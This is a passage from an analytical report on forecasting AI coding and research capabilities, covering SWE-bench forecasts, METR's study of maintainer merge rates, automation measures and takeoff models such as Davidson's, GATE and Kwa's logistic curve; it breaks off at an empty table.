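Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, put a measure of general ability between the date and the benchmark score. They took it from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models and choose the better one. The site turns these votes into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess, in which a player gains points by beating others. Elo ratings have no maximum, so a straight line can describe their growth:

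Elo = a × release date + b

The researchers fitted this line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outscored. The second step converts the rating into a benchmark score:

score = σ(c × Elo + d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Substituting the first formula into the second again makes the score a logistic function of the release date, with a limit of 100%. The two-step forecast therefore has the same shape as a direct fit, but it uses more data. Very few models ever hold the record on a benchmark, but the second step can also use weaker models, since they help to estimate what score goes with a given level of ability.

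To see whether this helps, the researchers ran a back-test on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, making forecasts from older data and comparing them with known results. They split 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted the curves to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted them to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

| Route to the benchmark score | Typical error for frontier models (points) |
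|---|---|
| Release date directly | 12.5 |
| Release date, then Elo | 9.5 |
| Release date, then PC-1 | 8.2 |
| Training computing power directly | 11.9 |
| Training computing power, then Elo | 19.7 |
| Training computing power, then PC-1 | 10.5 |

PC-1 is a single number that summarises a model's results on many benchmarks. It gave the smallest error, but Pimpale and colleagues chose Elo because almost every public frontier model has an Elo rating, while many lack some of the benchmark scores that PC-1 requires. The back-test is fairly weak support for a forecast a year ahead because some test periods were as short as two months, few of the models were at the frontier, and none of the six benchmarks required a model to work through a long task with tools.

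The researchers made two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified. The first assumed a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, which they ran with 17 models. The second also used the best results on public leaderboards, where developers had often tailored the scaffold to the benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% with the simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one.

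They predicted that by January 2026 the simple scaffold would reach 54% and the best systems 87%. The actual record was 80.9%, so the forecast for the best systems was about six points too high. The forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low, if Epoch AI's tests are a fair comparison. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page lists 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, a model from November 2025, and 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, from the following February. Epoch's scaffold is better than the one in the paper, but it is the same for every model, and it produced scores close to the companies' own. The large gap of early 2025 had mostly closed, probably because companies had since trained their models to use tools, so the models needed less help from the scaffold. The researchers had warned that their forecasts might be too low because most of their data predated reasoning models such as o1, which use more computing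 power to work through a problem before answering.

On RE-Bench, the method forecast a score of 0.73 for January 2026 and a score of 1 around December 2026. Gemini 3 Pro passed 1 more than a year before that. METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of the models whose scores Pimpale and colleagues used, which explains at least part of the error. The outcome fell within the 95% interval for reaching 1, but that interval spanned almost eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033.

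### How SWE-bench scores rose

When SWE-bench appeared in late 2023, the best model in its creators' tests solved 1.96% of the problems. Later scores form two separate series because developers switched from the full benchmark to the easier Verified set in 2024.

| Date | Set | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Full | 1.96% |
| August 2024 | Full | 20% |
| Early December 2024 | Verified | 55.0% |
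| 20 December 2024 | Verified | 71.7% |
| Mid-2025 | Verified | 74.5% |
| End of 2025 | Verified | 80.9% |
| Spring 2026 | Verified | 93.9% |

The first score above 90% appears to be the last one in the table, which Anthropic published when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It raised the record by 13 points, after months in which the best score had hardly moved. In Google DeepMind's comparison of February 2026, the newest models from three companies, four in all, scored between 79.6% and 80.8%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at the command line, the same models ranged from 54.0% to 68.5%. SWE-bench Verified had almost stopped separating them, which is the usual sign of saturation. But a forecaster who took the limit to be just above 80%, close to the 83.6% that follows from OpenAI's audit, would have wrongly ruled out a score of 90%.

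Most forecasters had expected SWE-bench Verified scores to rise faster in 2025. The AI 2027 scenario projected a score of 85% by the middle of that year. AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, acknowledged in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that the actual best was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The score had risen less than three points from about 72%, instead of thirteen. The median forecast for the end of the year in AI Digest's survey was 88%, seven points too high. Even Jonas Vollmer, an AI Futures Project staff member who came tenth out of 413 participants overall, expected too much progress, and this was his worst question, according to the organization's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

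Survey participants gave three reasons for their high forecasts: coding tasks suit reasoning models, companies were working specifically to raise this score, and benchmarks often saturate quickly once scores reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI's review found these arguments broadly right and had no good explanation for the shortfall. The review argued that faulty tasks probably had not held scores near 80%, since different models had between them solved 87% of the problems in Epoch's own runs. Mythos Preview's result supports that view, although some of its score may come from memorised solutions.

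Metaculus had the closest estimate for the end of 2025. Its latest estimate for *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* was 81.8%, less than a percentage point from the outcome. Metaculus forecasters can revise their answers as new models come out, so a late estimate is easier to get right than a survey answer from the start of the year. But an early Metaculus estimate of 77.3%, from only four forecasters, was also closer than the survey.

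The forecasts for the date of 90% were spread over more than two and a half years.

| Forecast | Date of 90% on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| Jurkovic, December 2024 | end of May 2025 |
| Metaculus, 15 forecasters | 7 January 2026 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, best systems | March 2026 |
| Pimpale and colleagues, simple scaffold | January 2028 |
| Outcome | spring 2026 |

Pimpale and colleagues came closest with their forecast for the best systems, and the outcome fell well within their 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027. Their success was partly luck. On their curve, scores rose steadily through the high 80s that winter, but the actual record stayed at about 81% until a single model made up the whole difference. Two announcements, o3 and Mythos Preview, account for almost 30 of the 39 points the record gained between December 2024 and spring 2026. A smooth curve can describe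 the record's average pace, but the date the record crosses a particular threshold depends heavily on when one company finishes and announces a model.

It also depends on whose scores count. Anthropic itself ran the tests that produced the 93.9% score. Epoch AI's page covers only the models Epoch has tested with its own scaffold, and the highest score there is 83%, so by that measure no model has yet reached 90%.

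## From passing tests to usable work

The simplest reading of a saturated coding benchmark is that AI can now do most software engineering. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made partly this argument in May 2026, soon after the company reported its score of 93.9%. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gave a probability of about 60% that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027.

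### Clark's argument from saturation

Clark begins with code because AI systems are software. He cites the rise in SWE-bench scores from about 2% to 93.9%, but doesn't separate the full set from the easier Verified subset. He calls the benchmark a reliable proxy for coding skill and for AI's effect on software engineering, and adds that most people he meets at the leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems.

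Clark next considers task length. METR's 50% time horizon grew from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Many of an AI researcher's tasks, such as cleaning data or launching experiments, take a few hours, so they fall within that range.

| Test | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench: reproduce a paper's results from its code | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
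| MLE-Bench: 75 machine-learning competitions | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
| Anthropic's task: speed up the training of a small language model | 2.9× (May 2025) | 52× (April 2026) |

A person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4× speed-up on Anthropic's task. AI does less well on PostTrainBench, in which it fine-tunes small models to raise their scores on other benchmarks. The best AI systems reached 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human experts made.

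The last step in Clark's argument is that AI research advances mostly through routine work, in which people make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. AI could therefore improve itself without original ideas, though more slowly than with them. He concludes that AI can already automate large parts of AI engineering, perhaps all of it, but he leaves open how much of AI research it can automate. His figure for 2027 is lower because he has doubts about AI's creativity. If full automation has not arrived by the end of 2028, he would take that as a sign that current methods have a fundamental deficiency.

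Clark acknowledges that every benchmark has flaws, and relies on the trend across all of them. Combining benchmarks helps when their flaws differ, because the errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't correct a flaw they all share. SWE-bench and the three tests in the table all use automatic scoring, so if automatic scoring overstates how useful the work is, adding more benchmarks of the same kind will repeat the error.

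### Maintainers judge the patches

METR's merge study of March 2026 measured the size of this error for SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. Two maintain scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one maintains Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one maintains pytest, which runs tests. They reviewed 296 AI patches on GitHub much as they would any pull request, and either accepted each patch or requested changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. The patches covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

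The main analysis counts a patch as a failure if it failed the automatic tests, even if a maintainer would have accepted it. This would understate the models' performance if the tests often rejected good work. To check, maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one issue. This is a much lower rate of faulty tests than OpenAI's audit found among hard problems, but METR did not pick the 31 patches at random.

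Maintainers are also inconsistent. To measure by how much, METR had them review 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years before. They accepted only about 68%. A fair comparison therefore sets a model's result against 68% instead of 100%:

corrected merge rate = share of tasks with an accepted patch / 0.68

If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its corrected rate is 50%. The test scores need no correction, because every human patch passes the tests. The maintainers rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to mergeable, which suggests that many of their rejections were for minor problems.

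After the correction, merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. METR also tried a more lenient standard, which counted any patch that a maintainer judged to be more than 80% of the way to being merged. The corrected results were very similar, so maintainers' strictness about final details does not explain the gap.

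Maintainers could give three reasons for refusing a patch: it did not properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its code was poor, for example long-winded or at odds with the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that did not fix the issue. Claude Opus 4 then had many fewer test failures and more patches whose only fault was code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved that quality. The reasons for refusal matter to a forecaster because a person can usually tidy up working code faster than they can work out why a fix fails.

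Some of the study's conditions favoured the models. METR removed leftover debugging files from the models' patches and asked maintainers to overlook missing tests. Other conditions worked against the models. The maintainers could not run the projects' usual automatic checks, and some may have recognised the human patches. Above all, the models could not revise their patches after a review, whereas human developers normally do. METR thinks better instructions could also remove many of the faults in the models' patches.

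METR found weaker evidence about the rate of improvement. Merge rates rose more slowly than test scores, by 9.6 percentage points a year (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that had set records, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In scikit-learn, merge rates rose faster than test scores. A forecaster can be fairly confident that there was a gap in 2024 and 2025, but not that it was widening.

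The gap looks larger when measured in time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes when its work was scored by the tests and about eight minutes when it was scored by the maintainers' decisions. These figures are rough, because SWE-bench tasks vary little in length and METR had to extrapolate. If the ratio stayed the same for later models and horizons doubled every seven months, a forecast that counts only mergeable work would show the same rate of growth but reach any given horizon about a year and a half later than one based on the tests.

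### What projects merge in practice

Records of real pull requests show higher acceptance rates. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that projects merged 57% of the pull requests in which AI agents tried to make software faster, compared with 65% of those by humans. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 73.5% of agents' pull requests to reorganise Python code were merged. But developers choose which jobs to give an agent and can discard a bad result before anyone else sees it, a filter that METR's sample didn't have.

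A merge is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems. The median time to merge an agent's performance change was 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes, which is hardly enough for a careful review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged performance fixes by coding agents. Only 18 met the researchers' standard for a real improvement, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Of 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the old code, so those tests could not show an improvement. Many of the merged refactorings also introduced new Pylint warnings, often while removing old ones.

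*Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examines 8,106 fixes attempted by five coding agents. Projects merged many of them but left a substantial fraction unmerged, either closed or still open, often because tests failed or the fix was incomplete, and sometimes because of timing or the project's workflow.

Whether reviewers accept a change also depends on who they think wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 79.5% of respondents said they would probably accept new tests by a human without asking for further explanation, provided the change passed the automatic checks. Only 61.5% said so of new tests by an AI. The difference was greatest for refactorings, where 146 people were less willing to accept the AI's version and 21 were more willing. This distrust probably explains little of METR's result, because METR did not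 tell maintainers the source of each patch, although they may sometimes have guessed it.

### Work that AI can check for itself

AI does far better when it can measure its own progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in April 2026 that this explains why models can complete some enormous software projects and still make poor decisions on small ones. He defines a class of software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to verify, and a narrower class, ESNI, whose tasks also need little "ideation", meaning that they can be done with ideas already on the internet.

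On such a task, the AI writes a set of tests, runs its program against them, fixes whatever fails and repeats this for as long as the budget lasts. A bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project, because a later test run exposes it. AI companies can also train models on these tasks more easily, since a computer can mark the results. Companies can mark some other tasks during training, but the model cannot check its own answers when it does the work. Greenblatt believes that performance drops sharply from easily checked tasks to these, and less sharply from these to work that is hard for anyone to check.

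He estimates that on 1 March 2026 the best public models had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on ESNI tasks, if users set them up well and spent about as much as human labour would cost. This is around 20 times their horizon on METR's tasks, and he had expected four times. He thinks their horizon on tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies is two or three times shorter than on METR's. Together these estimates imply that the horizon is 40 to 60 times shorter on the randomly picked tasks than on ESNI tasks, which suit AI best.

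Greenblatt bases this partly on his own trials, in which he used software that coordinates several AI agents.

| Kind of work | What the AI achieved, in human working time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two software projects of 3 to 30 person-years | 3 to 12 months of useful work | low code quality, poor priorities |
| Improving an already well-optimised piece of AI research | a few days to just over a week | finding and choosing ideas |
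| Small, fairly straightforward AI safety projects | a day to a few weeks | poor judgement of what is good |

In one of the software projects, the AI matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but its version had bugs and lacked some features. He had spent an hour or two writing guidance, and sometimes had to remind the AI of its priorities or tell it to keep going. In the research task, the AI spent most of its time making small adjustments and waiting for experiments to finish. He did not name the software projects or the research task, so others cannot repeat the trials or check his estimates of the human time.

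Those estimates also need careful reading, because an AI that finishes a year-long project has not necessarily shown that it can keep a complicated design in mind for a year. It may have repaired one failed test after another. A large team of programmers could complete many easily checked projects that way, even if each programmer stayed for only a few days. The low code quality in the trials suggests that AIs often can't keep such a design in mind, but that may not matter if the project only needs a program that works.

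Greenblatt expects the 50% horizon on fairly difficult ESNI tasks to reach years to decades by the end of 2026. The horizon at 90% success would be far shorter, more like hours or days. This gap suggests that even in this favourable class, some tasks contain a difficulty that the AI can't overcome with more attempts.

He thinks little current AI research belongs to this class. The exceptions include writing a fast version of a precisely specified experiment and building simple internal tools. Most research needs either expensive experiments to check a result or good judgement to choose and interpret experiments, and he thinks judgement is improving much more slowly than other skills. He therefore expects very strong performance on easily checked work to speed up AI research moderately, until something else holds it back.

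His forecasts are therefore lower than Clark's. He puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 26%, where full automation means that dismissing every human researcher would slow progress by only about 5%. Clark's 60% is for a different event, a model that can train its successor alone. Both forecasters were looking at models of the same generation, and both regard a lack of creativity or judgement as the main obstacle, but they disagree about how much of the work can go ahead without those qualities.

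### From a score of 90% to usable patches

METR's study can be used to estimate how many patches are usable when a model scores 90%. The five models passed the tests on 30, 51, 60, 61 and 63 of the 95 tasks, an average of 55.8%. Subtracting the corrected gap of 24.2 points gives a merge rate of 31.6%, or 0.57 times the test score. Subtracting the uncorrected gap of 34.9 points gives 20.9%, or 0.375 times the test score.

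| Method | Calculation | Usable patches at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the corrected gap | 90 − 24.2 | 66% |
| Multiply by the corrected ratio | 90 × 0.57 | 51% |
| Multiply by the uncorrected ratio | 90 × 0.375 | 34% |

Subtraction assumes that the number of passing but unusable patches stays the same as scores rise. Multiplication assumes that these patches remain the same share of all passing patches, which is more natural if new models solve more tasks but write code of the same quality. The 51% and 34% figures describe the same patches. Maintainers would merge about 34% as submitted, half the rate at which they accepted the human patches. The 34% figure is more useful to a company that wants to use AI patches without further work, while 51% is better for comparing AI with people.

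These figures extend the result well beyond the evidence, since the best model in the study passed only 66% of the tasks. If later models write better code, the true rate at a score of 90% is higher. A newer benchmark gives some idea of how these models perform against maintainers' standards. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Maintainers of 36 projects wrote the tasks and decided what a patch must do before they would merge it. Tests and AI graders check these requirements, and a patch that misses an essential one scores zero.

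In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. A mergeable patch can lose points for lesser faults, so the share of mergeable patches is at least as high as these scores. The 51.8% is close to the 51% above by coincidence, because the tasks differ and Cognition wanted its tasks to be challenging. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, so the June scores are not a guide to the current leaderboard.

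One FrontierCode task shows what ordinary tests can miss. The model has to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 printed the first line with the new function and sent the rest straight to the error output. Users see the same text as if the function had printed every line. But if someone later changes where the function prints, the first line of each warning will go to one place and the rest to another. The patch fails because the maintainer had made correct use of the function an essential requirement.

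### Why a rate of usable patches is not a share of a job

Even an accurate merge rate of 51% would not mean that AI can do half of an engineer's job. SWE-bench Verified uses clear, short, separable tasks because a computer can mark them and a model can attempt them without asking questions. Someone has already noticed the fault, decided it is worth fixing and described it well enough for three annotators to approve. The repair also doesn't have to wait for a colleague's work or a decision about the design of the whole program. In a real job, much of the effort goes into getting a problem to this stage. Brand and Denain point out that if AI takes over the small repairs, engineers still have system design, new features and creative problem-solving to do.

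A merge rate also differs from a share of work because it counts tasks rather than hours. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them on 20 issues like those in the benchmark, at half an hour each. If AI supplies usable patches for ten of the issues, it does five hours of the engineer's work, or 12.5% of the week. But the engineer doesn't know in advance which patches are usable, so they have to review all 20. At ten minutes each, the reviews take three hours and 20 minutes, which reduces the net saving to one hour and 40 minutes, or about 4% of the week. The saving grows if the engineer can quickly repair the other ten patches or send them back to the AI with comments. Better automatic tests would shorten the reviews, but only for faults that tests can detect, and the maintainers in METR's study rejected many patches for faults that the tests had missed.

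## From capability to the share of work automated

A forecaster who knows which tasks AI can do reliably still has to work out what share of the job those tasks make up. "40% automated" can mean that AI does 40% of the kinds of task in a job, does the tasks that used to fill 40% of the working time, writes 40% of the lines of code, or leads 40% of the projects.

### One research week, four percentages

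Suppose an AI researcher worked 40 hours a week on ten kinds of task before AI, and AI now does five of them on its own.

| Kind of task | Hours a week before AI | Who does it now |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code for experiments | 6 | AI |
| Cleaning data | 2 | AI |
| Writing tests | 2 | AI |
| Drawing charts | 1 | AI |
| Documenting code | 1 | AI |
| Reading papers | 4 | researcher |
| Finding out why training runs fail | 6 | researcher |
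| Interpreting results | 6 | researcher |
| Choosing and designing experiments | 7 | researcher |
| Meetings | 5 | researcher |

This week AI wrote 1,800 lines of code, and the researcher wrote 200 while fixing failed runs. The researcher has five projects under way. In one, preparing a new data set, AI plans every step, and the researcher only sets the goal and looks over the result.

| Unit | Calculation | Share automated |
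|---|---|---|
| Kinds of task | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| Working time before AI | 12 of 40 hours | 30% |
| Lines of code | 1,800 of 2,000 | 90% |
| Projects led by AI | 1 of 5 | 20% |

All four percentages are correct, but only the 30% belongs in the formula 1/(1 − *f*), because it is the share of time that AI has freed. The researcher now does the old work in 28 hours instead of 40, a speed-up of 1.43. The share of task kinds would wrongly give a speed-up of 2.

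The share of task kinds also depends on how finely the job is divided. If a manager splits "interpreting results" into three kinds of task, the share drops from 50% to 42%, although nobody works any differently. The share of projects depends on what counts as leading one. Under a stricter definition, in which whoever sets the goal leads the project, the share would be zero. Companies can count code more easily, and some publish the result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 50% of new code at Google, from an Alphabet earnings call.

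### Measuring automation inside an AI company

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures that companies, governments and outside researchers could track. Some concern safety and human oversight, but most relate to how much of AI research has been automated. The table lists seven of these.

| Measure | Possible sign of automation | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks of research tasks | Scores rise | Real research has vaguer goals and needs more coordination |
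| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger time savings | People misjudge their speed and may leave out tasks they no longer think of as theirs |
| Time tracking | Researchers spend more hours directing and reviewing AI | A change in company priorities can shift the hours too |
| Headcount | The company employs fewer researchers | Funding and the labour market also affect hiring |
| Use of computing power | More of it goes to the company's own AI agents | More efficient models need less |
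| Capital share | Computing takes up more of the research budget | Bigger training runs have the same effect |
| Permission lists | AI may take more actions without approval | Staff may grant exceptions or approve requests without looking |

Time tracking comes closest to measuring the share of working time. Software would sort the activity on researchers' screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments and reviewing AI output. But it can only record the hours people work now, so the company would also need a record from before AI. In the invented week, for example, the researcher no longer writes experiment code, and the software cannot show that this once took six hours.

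The capital share is easier to calculate, since companies already keep the accounts:

capital share = computing costs for R&D / total R&D spending

Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff, for a capital share of 75%. If it triples its computing budget to pay for a larger training run, the share rises to 90%, even if AI has taken over no tasks. Headcount, on the other hand, can understate automation. As AI takes over some tasks, the people who do the remaining ones may become more valuable, so a company may hire more of them until AI can do everything.

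Chan and colleagues also warn that, even with better data, measures of automation might not track the pace of progress. AI might do nearly all of the research but still depend on people for one activity, such as setting the overall direction. The measures would show a high level of automation, but progress might hardly speed up. Once AI took over that last activity, progress could accelerate dramatically with little change in the measures. Chan and colleagues recommend using several measures together, because each has different faults. They also recommend having outsiders check the results, because a company might understate automation for fear of government intervention.

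### The automation curve

These measures describe automation that has already happened. To predict future automation, forecasters use an automation curve. They rank tasks by the capability AI needs to do them, give each task a weight, and add up the weights of all tasks that require no more than a given level of capability.

For the invented week, suppose that we know how much effective compute each of the remaining tasks requires.

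| Effective compute (today = 1) | What AI can newly do | Share of the old week automated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the five tasks it already does | 30% |
| 3 | reading papers | 40% |
| 10 | finding out why runs fail | 55% |
| 100 | interpreting results | 70% |
| 1,000 | choosing and designing experiments | 87.5% |
| 10,000 | meetings | 100% |

With only ten tasks the curve rises in steps, but with thousands of smaller ones it would be almost smooth. It is steep where many tasks need similar levels of capability and flat where few do. A forecaster who expects effective compute to grow tenfold in a year would predict that the share of work automated will rise from 30% to 55%.

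The method assumes that all tasks can be ranked on a single scale, although AI is often good at things people find hard and bad at things they find easy. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a more flexible rule for automation in general. In its model, a firm uses machines for a task when that costs less than using workers. This depends on how productive each is at that task, so the automated tasks need not all lie at one end of a ranking. The rule is more realistic, but applying it to AI research would require knowing far more about each task.

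### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long AI will take to get from 20% to 100% of the cognitive tasks in the economy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, published the work. Davidson weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so an hour of better-paid work counts for more. If a junior earning $100 an hour had done the 12 automated hours of the invented week, and a senior earning $200 an hour had done the other 28, the share automated would be 18% instead of 30%.

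Davidson says AI can "readily" perform a task if organisations could profitably adapt their software and working practices to use AI for it within a year. For AI to be able to automate the task, there must also be enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. Both conditions can be met before anyone uses AI for the task.

Davidson's best guess is that, with the algorithms of 2020, it would take 10³² arithmetic operations (FLOP) to train AI that can do 20% of the tasks and 10³⁶ to train AI that can do all of them. He calls this 10,000-fold difference, or four orders of magnitude, the effective FLOP gap, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. According to a forum version of the work, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he interpolates between the two points to find the requirements for other percentages. If the line between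 them is straight on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 20 percentage points, so AI reaches 40% at 10³³ operations and 60% at 10³⁴.

The evidence for the size of the gap is indirect:

- GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's. Davidson guesses that two more improvements as big as that one might cross the gap, which implies about five orders of magnitude.
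- People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher on average. Extending this to a brain ten times as large suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude, but Davidson admits that the extrapolation is heroic. It also ignores AI's uneven abilities.
- Companies may find it hard to automate only part of a job. In that case AI would need to be nearly good enough for the whole job before it could readily do any of it, which makes the gap smaller.
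- If harder tasks require training on work that lasts weeks instead of seconds, the gap could be more than five orders of magnitude.

Davidson converts the gap into a length of time by dividing it by the growth rate of effective compute. At half an order of magnitude a year, four orders take eight years. His Full Takeoff Model then simulates investment, hardware and software in more detail, and lets AI speed up research as it automates more tasks. With his best-guess inputs, the transition takes about 12 years without this feedback and five with it. Across 10,000 simulations with varied inputs, the median transition was about three years and the median date for 100% was 2043. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a slightly longer median transition, 3.6 years, and a slightly later median date, 2045.

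Davidson expects AI to automate research and development somewhat earlier than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already be able to do 40% of those in R&D. A percentage for the economy is therefore not interchangeable with one for AI research, such as Jurkovic's. If the requirement for 100% automation stays the same, a wider gap between it and the requirement for 20% surprisingly brings full automation sooner, because AI reaches 20% earlier and has more time to help with the research.

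The full *Takeoff speeds report* illustrates the curve with the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of a landscape, in which rising water stands for AI's growing abilities. The area of each region is proportional to the value of its tasks, or to their share of R&D, and the flooded area is the share that AI can do. But nobody has measured these areas, and Davidson says his percentages are hard to measure and risk being "made-up concepts" from a growth model.

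### GATE

Epoch AI uses the same idea in a model of the whole economy, which it presented in *GATE* (2025). The model represents work as a continuous range of tasks, ordered by the effective compute AI needs for them. The share automated is

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀), with C₀ = T / 10^Δ

Here C is the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted for the extra ability a model gains when it uses more compute to answer. T is the amount needed to automate everything, Δ is the gap between C₀ and T in orders of magnitude, and f₀ is the share automated at the start. Below C₀ the share stays at f₀, and above T it is 100%. With f₀ at 20%, T at 10³⁶ and Δ at 4, the formula passes through both of Davidson's points. If the gap is halved to two orders of magnitude, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 40 percentage points instead of 20.

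Epoch AI chooses the starting share so that the model's spending on computing, as a share of world output, matches the actual figure. It does not get the starting share from observing people at work. GATE leaves out the creation of new tasks and the differences between kinds of task, such as manual and cognitive work. Users can change the inputs, and Epoch AI does not present the results as its own predictions. It considers the model most useful for studying the general pattern of automation and considers the exact numbers much less reliable.

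### The logistic form

GATE's line has a sharp corner at each end. Thomas Kwa, lead author of the time-horizon paper, uses a smooth curve in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a research note from February 2026:

f = σ(v(log E − log E_half)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The share *f* refers to tasks in AI research and development. E is the effective compute of the best AI, and E_half is the level at which AI can automate half of the tasks. The function σ turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and v, the automation velocity, determines how quickly the share rises as E grows. The logarithms are natural ones. We can also write the formula as

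f / (1 − f) = (E / E_half)^v

The left side is the ratio of automated to remaining work. When effective compute E equals E_half, the ratio is 1, so AI does half of the work. Multiplying E by e^(1/v) from there raises the ratio to e, or about 2.72, and AI's share of the work to 2.72/3.72, or 73%.

Kwa assumes that 1/v lies between 1.5 and 4.2, while his colleague David Rein would put it between 2.1 and 4.2. Kwa also assumes that software efficiency currently grows fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The times in the table are based on this rate staying constant.

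| 1/v | Growth needed from 50% to 73% | Time needed | Growth needed from 50% to 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (fast) | 4.5× | 7 months | about 1,000× |
| 2.1 | 8.2× | 10 months | about 16,000× |
| 3.6 | 37× | 17 months | about 15 million× |
| 4.2 (slow) | 67× | 20 months | about 240 million× |

A slow curve takes almost three times as long as a fast one to go from 50% to 73% automated, and the ratio is the same between any other two percentages. Kwa calls the inputs educated guesses. He estimates that between 25% and 50% of the work was automated in January 2026. If the share was 50%, AI had already reached E_half, but if it was 25%, effective compute still had to grow fivefold on the fast curve or a hundredfold on the slow one to reach it.

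### Where the curve ends

GATE's curve reaches exactly 100% at a finite level of effective compute. Kwa deliberately made the cautious choice of a curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. The AI Futures Model, the more complex forecast that Kwa based his on, uses a logistic curve for coding that would level off at 105%. The extra 5% serves only to make the curve cross 100% at a finite point and doesn't represent any work. At that point, the same curve with a ceiling of 100% would be at about 95%. Kwa finds the figure of 105% somewhat arbitrary.

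The difference matters because the last few percent have a large effect on speed. If people still have to do 5% of the work, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *f*) = 20 times, however fast AI does the rest. The curve could also level off below 100%, for example if a company always required a person to approve large training runs. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which people always do a small set of tasks, and others in which they don't. Output per person over the next 75 years is very similar in all of them, because growth accelerates slowly even with full automation. These results are preliminary, and the economists describe their estimates of past automation, which they got by asking ChatGPT, as the weak point of their work. In AI research, where Kwa expects 99% automation within a decade, the last few percent could matter much sooner.

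Davidson's two points and Kwa's formula agree quite well in the middle of the range, but they differ on how many tasks are much harder than the rest. On a straight logarithmic line between Davidson's points, effective compute has to grow 1,000-fold to go from 20% to 80% automation, and a logistic curve with 1/v of about 2.5 needs the same. The line then needs only another tenfold increase to reach 100%, while the logistic curve needs about 3,000-fold to reach 99%. This slower approach to full automation is Kwa's main argument for the logistic form. He thinks that once AI does more than half of the work, each further gain in capability should automate a constant fraction of what remains.

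Research may not fit either shape. It may consist largely of tasks that AI can check for itself, where Greenblatt found AI strongest, and tasks that need judgement. The curve could then rise quickly through the first group, stay almost flat for a while, and rise again later. In that case, a logistic curve fitted to the first rise would predict far too much automation.

### When the list of tasks changes

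All of these curves are based on a fixed list of work. But when code takes less effort to produce, people tend to do things they would once have skipped, and someone has to review what AI produces. Chan and colleagues expect people to spend more of their time checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. Suppose the hypothetical researcher spends four of the 12 freed hours on review and eight on new work, while AI also builds internal tools that would have taken a person 20 hours. The total is now 72 hours of work, measured by how long it would take people, and AI does 32 of them.

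| List of tasks | Calculation | Share automated |
|---|---|---|
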